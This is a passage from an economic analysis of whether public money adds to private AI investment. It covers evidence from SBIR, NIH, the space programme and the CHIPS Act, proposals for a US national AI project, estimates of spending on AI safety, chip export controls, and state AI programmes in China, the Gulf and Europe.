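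Some larger claims for SBIR are weaker evidence that public money adds to private spending. Cohen et al. (2026) report that companies in the Pentagon's part of the programme attract more than $4 of other Pentagon funding for each SBIR dollar. But that funding is also public money, and good companies might have won those contracts without SBIR.

### Effects on a whole industry or country

A grant can also affect companies that never receive it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. The NIH scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the money runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than others. If ten applications in one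 area score close to the cutoff, about five would be expected to win. If seven win, the area gets extra funding that has little to do with its promise.

Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents. They counted all private patents in related areas, including those that didn't build on NIH research, so the count would have fallen if public research had driven companies away. Half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. The study doesn't show whether companies spent more on research, since public discoveries might have let them produce more patents for the same money.

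*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) looked at spending directly, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, so the economists used changes in defence research funding predicted from national military budgets. When a country rearms, for example, its aerospace industry usually receives a large share of the money, whether or not aerospace has become a better investment. They found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research.

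The dollar value of that effect depends on how much companies and the government were already spending. If companies spend $9 billion and the government $1 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $450–540 million of private money. If each side spends $5 billion, an extra $500 million would bring in only $250–300 million. The percentages would give absurd results for frontier AI, where the government pays for very little. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI developers are worth up to $800 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI alone are spending about $90 billion a year on compute. The percentages would imply that another $80 million of contracts would draw $4.5–5.4 billion more from those two companies.

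An increase in one industry may also reduce research in another. If aerospace companies hire engineers from car makers, research grows in aerospace but not in the country as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoided this problem by using national data from 1948 to 2021. They studied the history of every large change in research funding at five US agencies and kept only those that did not seem to be responses to the economy or to new scientific opportunities. Private research spending rose only slightly after increases in civilian funding. It rose more after increases in defence funding, but the rise later reversed.

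Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that publicly funded civilian research returned 140 to 210 percent a year to the economy through higher productivity. Most of the gain took 8 to 15 years to appear. Public research can therefore be an excellent investment for a country even if it barely changes what companies spend. A developer setting next year's budget would see little of the benefit.

### What the space programme did for the economy

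The space programme is a closer parallel to a large public AI project, because the government paid companies to reach a fixed goal quickly. NASA chose contractors that already had useful technology, and those companies might have grown without its contracts. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology and searched US patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. The patents showed which industries in which counties were ready for space work before NASA existed. They compared those industries with others until 1992.

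In *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), Kantor and Whalley say that employment, output and capital grew by 35 to 50 percent in the industries that were ready for space work. Neighbouring industries and counties did not benefit, and the companies did not become noticeably more productive. Each dollar of space spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general (Florida State University, 2026). An earlier draft (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) put the gain at $1.60, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the draft also found no sign that new technology had spread to nearby companies.

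This is hard to reconcile with the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, because NASA accounted for most of the extra civilian funding in their data. The two studies may be measuring different benefits. Comparing counties can't detect knowledge that helped every county equally, and Kantor and Whalley leave out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing. National data include all of these, but estimates of the space programme's effects based on them can also include the effects of other changes in the 1960s.

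Kantor's explanation is that the Moon landing mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. A public project to train one very large AI model with known methods would be similar, so its value would depend mainly on the model itself.

### When public money raises pay and prices

Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years. A sudden increase in public funding therefore raises pay before it raises the number of scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data to show that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' wages. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, 23 to 33 percent of the apparent increase in research was higher pay.

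Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This difference supports the view that defence spending caused the rise. Companies without federal contracts also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research.

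Pay can rise for reasons other than a scarcity of workers. Howell found that winning a first energy grant raised a company's average wages by about 11 percent. The increase went especially to long-serving employees, who seem to have accepted low pay while the company was short of cash, in return for more later.

Experienced AI researchers are scarcer than engineers. Suppose a public programme raises total spending on their salaries by 10 percent, but the number of researchers can grow by only 2 percent in the time available. Pay would rise by about 8 percent, and a laboratory with a fixed salary budget and no grant would have to employ about 7 percent fewer researchers. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised US policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities could train enough of them. Funding more doctoral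 students would take longer, but it would increase the supply.

The same reasoning applies to chips. If ε again measures how readily supply grows when prices rise, and other buyers' budgets stay the same, a small public purchase takes a share of about

1 ÷ (1 + ε)

of its chips from those buyers. With an ε of 0.5, which is plausible over a year or so, two-thirds of the chips in a new public data centre would otherwise have gone to somebody else. If ε rises to 2 as factories expand, the share falls to one-third. Fully subsidising one developer's chips could thus greatly increase its own computing while adding much less to the country's.

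### The CHIPS Act and public computing

Subsidies for chip factories should raise ε, but their effect on private investment is hard to measure. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 offered companies grants and a 25 percent tax credit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had announced a $12 billion factory in Arizona in May 2020, before the act passed. It raised its planned investment to $40 billion in December 2022 and to $65 billion in April 2024, when the government offered it $6.6 billion in grants.

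If the tax credit covered the whole $65 billion, total public support would be about $23 billion. If TSMC would have kept to its original 2020 plan without the act, the act added $53 billion of construction, $30 billion of it private money. If TSMC would have built everything anyway because demand for AI chips was growing, the act replaced $23 billion of the company's own money. The announcements can't show which is closer to the truth. The 2020 plan is also a doubtful baseline, because TSMC made it with promises of federal support. In March 2025 TSMC added another $100 billion without new grants, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

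In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for factories that open in 2026 or later, as long as construction starts before 2027. Some of those factories were already under construction, so the extra ten percentage points can't have caused the decision to build them, though they may have helped the owners finish sooner or build more.

In February 2025, three months after the government finalised a grant of nearly $8 billion to Intel, the company delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030. Howell's results might suggest that a grant would raise Intel's investment more than TSMC's, because Intel had much less money to spare, but Intel also lacked customers, which a construction grant doesn't supply. When the government later exchanged the unpaid grants for shares, it dropped most of the construction milestones, which weakened the link between the money and new factories.

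Public computing programmes mostly serve people who could not buy much computing themselves. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, giving researchers and students access to computers, data and models. Companies also contributed, with Nvidia pledging $30 million of computing and software. OpenAI spends about that much on compute every five hours in 2026. A programme of that size can't noticeably raise the price of chips, and it could not displace much private spending because its users had no large private budgets.

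No study has yet measured the effects of that access as Howell measured those of energy grants, but research on funding cuts gives some indication. Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 US universities whose fields lost federal money. The cuts nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-technology company and reduced publications, especially of basic research, but doubled the chance of being named on a patent. This was partly because private funders stepped in and often kept the rights to the results. Private money can therefore make up for lost public money without paying for the same kind of research.

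### Which developers would respond

Almost none of this evidence comes from companies like the leading AI developers. The grants Howell studied were worth $150,000 each, while Anthropic has nearly $250 billion in hand and the hyperscalers can borrow cheaply. A company that can already finance its plans has little reason to change them when it receives a grant, so public money for its next training run would probably replace private money or bid up the price of chips.

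Subsidies have even less effect when the prize is very large. Howell and colleagues found that tax credits for people who invest in start-ups increased the number of such investments by about 18 percent but did not measurably increase jobs or the number of new high-technology companies. Professional investors, who hope for a few enormous successes, largely ignored the credits. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." A developer pursuing a $1 trillion prize has a similar reason to give subsidies little weight.

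OpenAI is harder to judge, because it is very large but expects to use up $278 billion of cash, most of which it must raise from outsiders. If investors refused, public loans or guarantees could pay for data centres that it would otherwise cancel. But while chips are scarce, some of the chips in those data centres would otherwise have gone to other developers. We can't estimate that share from the studies of small companies.

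New companies with an untested method should respond much more, because investors can't easily judge the method and a modest grant can pay for the experiment that would convince them. For $1 billion, about a week of OpenAI's compute spending, a government could make about 6,700 grants of $150,000. If each raised the chance of venture funding by nine percentage points, about 600 more companies would receive it. The effect would surely shrink at that scale, since the Department of Energy's two offices awarded only $884 million in three decades, and many AI experiments cost far more than $150,000.

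A grant programme's rules matter as well as its choice of recipients. In US Air Force competitions that let companies propose their own ideas, winning made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology. Winning a competition with a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect. AI methods change quickly, so a programme that forbade companies to change their plans would probably lose the best applicants, as the larger energy grants did.

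Even at a rich developer, a subsidy adds most when it funds research whose benefits would go mostly to others. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities, for example, are more useful if every developer can adopt them, so no single developer has much reason to pay their full cost. University groups could do much of this work if they had enough computing power, and would also train more researchers.

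## When the government is the main investor

A government that pays for an AI project can benefit from the finished system without selling it. In the running example, counting the whole $20 trillion of social value instead of the developer's $1 trillion raises the best budget from $322 billion to $921 billion.

A national government answers to its own citizens and may ignore gains abroad. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output. If Americans received the same share of the benefits, their government would count $5.25 trillion in benefits, and its best budget would be $654 billion. The government might also value having the system before a hostile power does. If that were worth another $5 trillion, the best budget would rise to $787 billion.

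Disasters matter more to a government than to a developer, which can lose no more than the company is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, a disaster that killed 3 percent of Americans would cost about $100 trillion. If the finished system had a 10 percent chance of causing such a disaster, the average loss of $10 trillion would exceed the $5.25 trillion gain, and the government should spend nothing on building it. If precautions cut the chance to 2 percent, the best budget would be $558 billion, and it should be willing to pay up to $2.5 trillion for the precautions.

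A government can also tax and compel. The Defense Production Act lets US agencies put their own orders ahead of other customers', and Berg and Ho note that the government used it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. But taxes discourage work and investment. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.30, the best budget falls from $654 billion to $601 billion. And unlike a developer with $250 billion in the bank, the government normally needs Congress to vote it money each year. A data centre takes about two years to build, so an election can end a project halfway through.

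### Spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that, in most of the cases he considers, a society is justified in spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

The reasoning starts from the value of a life. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, a person whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, which is more than a year's US output per person. How much society should actually spend depends on how well the money works. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

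s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With δ at 1 percent, η at 0.01 and v at 180, the best share is about 1.8 percent.

In the full model in Jones's January 2025 draft, the risk falls towards a floor as spending rises. In the main case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

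| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Danger comes in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 percent |
| Future people count too, equal in number to the present population | 29.5 percent |
| Average of 10 million simulations with varied assumptions | 8.1 percent |

The best share varied widely around the average. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in 33 percent. By Jones's approximation, it would also be zero in the main case if spending were less than a third as effective as assumed. Nobody has measured how effective the spending is, so that assumption is the weakest part of the estimate.

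Jones's budget of one percent of US GDP, about $315 billion a year, is for making AI safer, not more capable. Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on reducing the danger. A government that spent $315 billion a year on larger training runs could raise the risk that Jones wants to lower.

It would also be hard to spend so much on safety research quickly. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, $315 billion would employ 315,000 people, and much of a sudden increase would go into higher pay. But lowering the risk doesn't have to mean hiring researchers. Jones draws a comparison with Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Delaying a dangerous model would have the same kind of cost in lost output. Jones concedes that 4 percent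 may not have been the right response to Covid.

Jones also raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A 10 percent tax on the $479 billion of AI servers that TrendForce expects the world to buy in 2026 would bring in at most $48 billion. Even if the US government collected all of it, that would be only 0.15 percent of US GDP.

### What a US national project could build

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. That share comes to $122 billion or $244 billion a year.

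At the higher figure, three years of spending would give a 100-day run of

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The result is proportional to the budget, and the 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. A dollar of hardware performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and new chips do 30 percent more per dollar each year. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. In practice the chips reach 40 percent of their maximum speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles that speed.

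Their other method starts from Nvidia's sales. US companies already had about $99 billion of AI hardware in use, and Berg and Ho expected them to buy around $230 billion more each year. Together, this hardware would match the computing power of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

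One analysis estimated that such a training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. It forecast that electricity would be less of an obstacle than chips, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027.

The 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. Twenty-seven million actual H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, but Berg and Ho also seem to have scaled the power down because the chips run at only 40 percent of their maximum speed. A chip that is waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without scaling the power down, the run would need about 18 gigawatts. Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre gives a similar result, since $244 billion a year for three years would buy about 19 gigawatts. The gas plants planned for 2027 would supply less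 than half of that.

Berg and Ho leave out several other difficulties. They assume that the money and political support are available. A war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to start a project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. And developers usually test a method at intermediate sizes before a very large run, which takes time however much money they have.

### New money and pooled computers

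Most of the gain in this estimate may come from pooling computers rather than from public money. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be about 53 times as big as the one for Grok 3 in February 2025. Berg and Ho estimate a run 500 times as big as Grok 3's, so the project would make the largest run about nine times as big as the trend alone would.

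Berg and Ho estimate that bringing the country's AI computers under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, even if nobody bought another chip. At fourfold growth a year, that equals about a year of progress. It leaves a factor of only about two for everything else, including new money and using more of the machines for a single run. The method based on Nvidia's sales includes no new money, because it adds up what private companies were going to buy anyway.

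Pooling companies' computers has costs that don't appear in a public budget, because the machines are already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so taking all their computers for 100 days would interrupt about $30 billion of sales. Merging just those two companies would less than double OpenAI's computing power, because Anthropic spends less on compute than OpenAI does. To reach four or five times OpenAI's current computing power, the government would also need the computers of Google, Meta and xAI, and perhaps those that cloud companies rent to other customers.

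A single project could also spend all its money on a method that doesn't work. Suppose five laboratories each spend $160 billion on a different approach, each approach has a 50 percent chance of being hopeless, and K is $200 billion for those that can work. The chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is 80 percent. One project that spent $800 billion on a single approach would have only a 49 percent chance of success. A national project could divide its money among several approaches, but then it would lose the advantage of one large run.

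### What 2026 spending does to the case for public money

Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would mean spending $244 billion a year. When Berg and Ho wrote, that was comparable to what they expected US companies to spend on all AI hardware. In 2026 it is a third of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend, and a little more than Amazon's budget alone. Not all of the companies' spending goes on AI, but a government could no longer transform the industry just by spending $244 billion a year.

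The government would also have to compete with private companies for the same chips. Suppose it added $244 billion a year to about $730 billion of private spending, and supply grew by half a percent for each 1 percent rise in prices. Prices would rise by 21 percent and total capacity by only 10 percent. Private companies with fixed budgets would get 17 percent less capacity than before.

In the running example, five competing developers together spend $800 billion, which gives a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the government raised the total to $921 billion, the chance would rise by one percentage point. That increase would be worth about $166 billion to the world and cost $121 billion, a net gain of only about $45 billion. If the government counted only American benefits, the best total would be $654 billion, which is less than the five already spend. These figures assume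 that each developer's work adds to the others'. If they mostly repeat the same experiments, a government could achieve more by getting them to share results, which costs little.

The case for public money is stronger for work that private companies would not do, such as shared safety tests and military systems with no private customers. It is also stronger for chip factories and power stations, which help every developer. If private investors lost confidence, a government could keep research going and buy idle data centres cheaply.

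### The argument over a national project

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. The commission made 32 recommendations in all, and it named Chinese state-led investment as a key driver of the country's technological progress, SpaceNews reports. A year later it urged Congress to fund a large initiative in quantum technology (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025), and its top proposal was a single agency for export controls, sanctions and other economic tools (LatestLY).

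Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest argument for a government AI project in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress providing trillions of dollars. The laboratories and cloud companies might stay private and form a joint venture under defence contracts, like those Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon.

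Aschenbrenner's main reason for favouring a government project is security. A private company probably can't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a stolen copy would wipe out a lead that had cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Protecting the models would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of the data centres. Aschenbrenner also thinks it reckless to leave what may be the most powerful military technology under a chief executive's control. A single project could also use part of its lead to solve safety problems, whereas competing companies would be afraid to slow down.

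The race model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports the last point. When teams know only their own capability, cutting the number of teams from five to two can lower the risk of disaster from 67 to 33 percent. But a national project ends only the race between American companies. It could make the race with China more hostile, which raises the risk in the same model. It might even draw China into a race it hadn't entered. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers currently want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A US project could change that policy.

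Opponents also point out that governments usually buy strategic technologies without owning their makers. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity, steel and computers, most of which private companies supply. Armed forces keep the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the rest of the supply chain open. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a bomb has no other use. If an AI model is more like electricity, useful in thousands of products once adapted, a government can protect its own applications without controlling the laboratories.

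The comparison with electricity is weak on security, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it at once on ordinary data-centre hardware, whereas a power station can't be copied. The more a model can do without special adaptation, the more its weights need protecting. But a government could demand much stricter security from private companies, as it does from defence contractors, without merging them or paying for their training runs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray.

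History gives a rough idea of how often the US government takes control. In a tally of 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023, with partial credit for shared inventions, 7.7 (28 percent) came from projects in which the government made at least half of the important decisions.

| Group of innovations | Share under US government control |
|---|---|
| All | 28 percent |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 35 percent |
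| In peacetime | 19 percent |
| Costing the equivalent of over $1 billion today | 38 percent |
| Costing less | 24 percent |

Transformative AI would belong in the expensive group, but that group has only eight members, three of them under government control. With so few cases, the overall rate could plausibly be from 15 to 47 percent, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The tally also doesn't account for what is unusual about AI. Most importantly, private companies already spend more on it than the government spent on any of its famous projects.

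Aschenbrenner's forecast was partly right by the end of 2026. He expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that rate in the third quarter. He also expected alarm in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The government was also slow to start the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only about $6,000, and that a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. In 2020 Congress approved more than 10 percent of GDP for the pandemic within weeks, so present budgets are a poor guide to what it would do in an emergency.

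### US policy in December 2026

Berg and Ho define a national project as one that the government starts, that pools private computers, and that spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. No US programme has all three features.

The Genesis Mission comes closest, at least in its language. Officials compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The government's website for its AI programmes, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a partnership between 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the mission in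 July 2026, for 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies 19, in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and quantum computing. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, it would be 0.016 percent of GDP, a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

The government is also paying more attention to frontier developers. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence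 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that national security would lead the government to get involved, but a task force doesn't own computers or pay for training runs.

A large appropriation looks unlikely soon. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says their leaders treat the result partly as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. A national project would need money from that Congress, cooperation from a Republican president and, most likely, contracts with the same technology companies.

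### Chip export controls

A government that wants its own companies to stay ahead can also make it harder for foreign rivals to buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers had been using data centres in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent such chips remotely (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for five more countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where the risk of smuggling is high.

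In the contest model, suppose two developers compete for $1 trillion and such controls halve the computing that each of the second developer's dollars buys. The first developer then has less reason to spend, and each developer's budget falls from $250 billion to $222 billion. The first developer still benefits, because its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent and its expected gain rises from $250 billion to $444 billion.

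Rhodium Group estimated how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies can use.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent US chips through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, including against smuggling | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

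US companies would need over 70 percent more computing power to widen their 2027 lead over China from 7-fold to 12-fold by building. Enforcing export controls costs taxpayers far less than that, although Nvidia loses sales and China may retaliate. By 2030, China's own chip factories matter as much as US policy. Strict controls with fast growth in Chinese chip production leave the same gap as looser controls with slow growth. Opponents, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argue that tight controls push China to build those factories sooner. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict and looser controls.

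Some evidence suggests that the controls work. According to Newtalk's *算力缺口「相當大」* (2026), the US-China commission's 2026 report calls China's shortage of computing power considerable and blames it mainly on US export controls. Chinese military units have kept trying to buy Nvidia's best chips because domestic ones still perform much worse. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the controls keep China's military behind.

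### State-led investment in China, the Gulf and Europe

The four largest US hyperscalers spend about $2 billion a day, which makes most public programmes look small.

| Public programme | Amount | Days of the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | over $5 billion | 2 to 3 |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | 12 |
| China's third national chip fund | $47 billion | 24 |
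| China's draft data-centre plan | $295 billion over five years | 30 a year |
| Berg and Ho's US national project | $122–244 billion a year | 61 to 122 a year |

China has the largest plan. In June 2026 it was drafting a five-year, roughly $295 billion programme to build a national network of AI data centres, with at least 80 percent of the technology made in China (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). State telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites and link them by 2028, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. The plan averages $59 billion a year, or about 0.3 percent of China's GDP. That is close to the Manhattan Project's peak share of the US economy, but only 8 percent of what the four US companies are spending.

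Chip supply, rather than money, may be the main limit on China's AI build-out. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that domestic factories may not produce enough chips. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. If chip output can't grow, a bigger budget for Chinese-made chips mostly raises their price.

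The chip fund is meant to ease that shortage. China set up the third and largest round in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan. *China's AI Silicon at the Sanctions Frontier* (2026), an anonymous online compilation, cites Reuters for that figure. The fund also serves a political aim. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a national effort to make China self-reliant in AI, from chips to software, according to MERICS, a German research institute. A state with that goal may be willing to lose money on a chip factory that a private investor would refuse to build.

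China's government also supports developers directly. A joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, which lets them offer models at prices that American companies struggle to match. The committees want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress state support. If they are right, Chinese taxpayers are paying for part of the price competition that lowers every developer's captured share. That could give US companies less reason to invest, even if China never builds the best model. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China, aware of its constraints, is concentrating on putting AI to use.

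Gulf states have a lot of capital but relatively little computing industry, so they invest in foreign AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. The region's sovereign funds own more than $4 trillion of assets. Moving 5 percent of that into AI would provide over $200 billion, most of what OpenAI expects to need from investors. Like a US government shareholding, a Gulf stake helps a developer that is short of finance but doesn't change how much it would be best for the developer to spend.

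The Gulf states also want data centres at home. Abu Dhabi is building a campus designed for five gigawatts, with OpenAI as a main tenant, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both have cheap energy and capital, but they need US permission to import the chips. The US government can therefore influence what these states build with their own money.

The European Union has the most modest aims. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, as part of a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Companies are to pay for most of the construction. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, five gigafactories would have less than 6 percent of the computing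 power in Berg and Ho's national project. That could be enough for European companies and universities to train specialised models, but a developer trying to match the largest American training runs would have to find computing power elsewhere.
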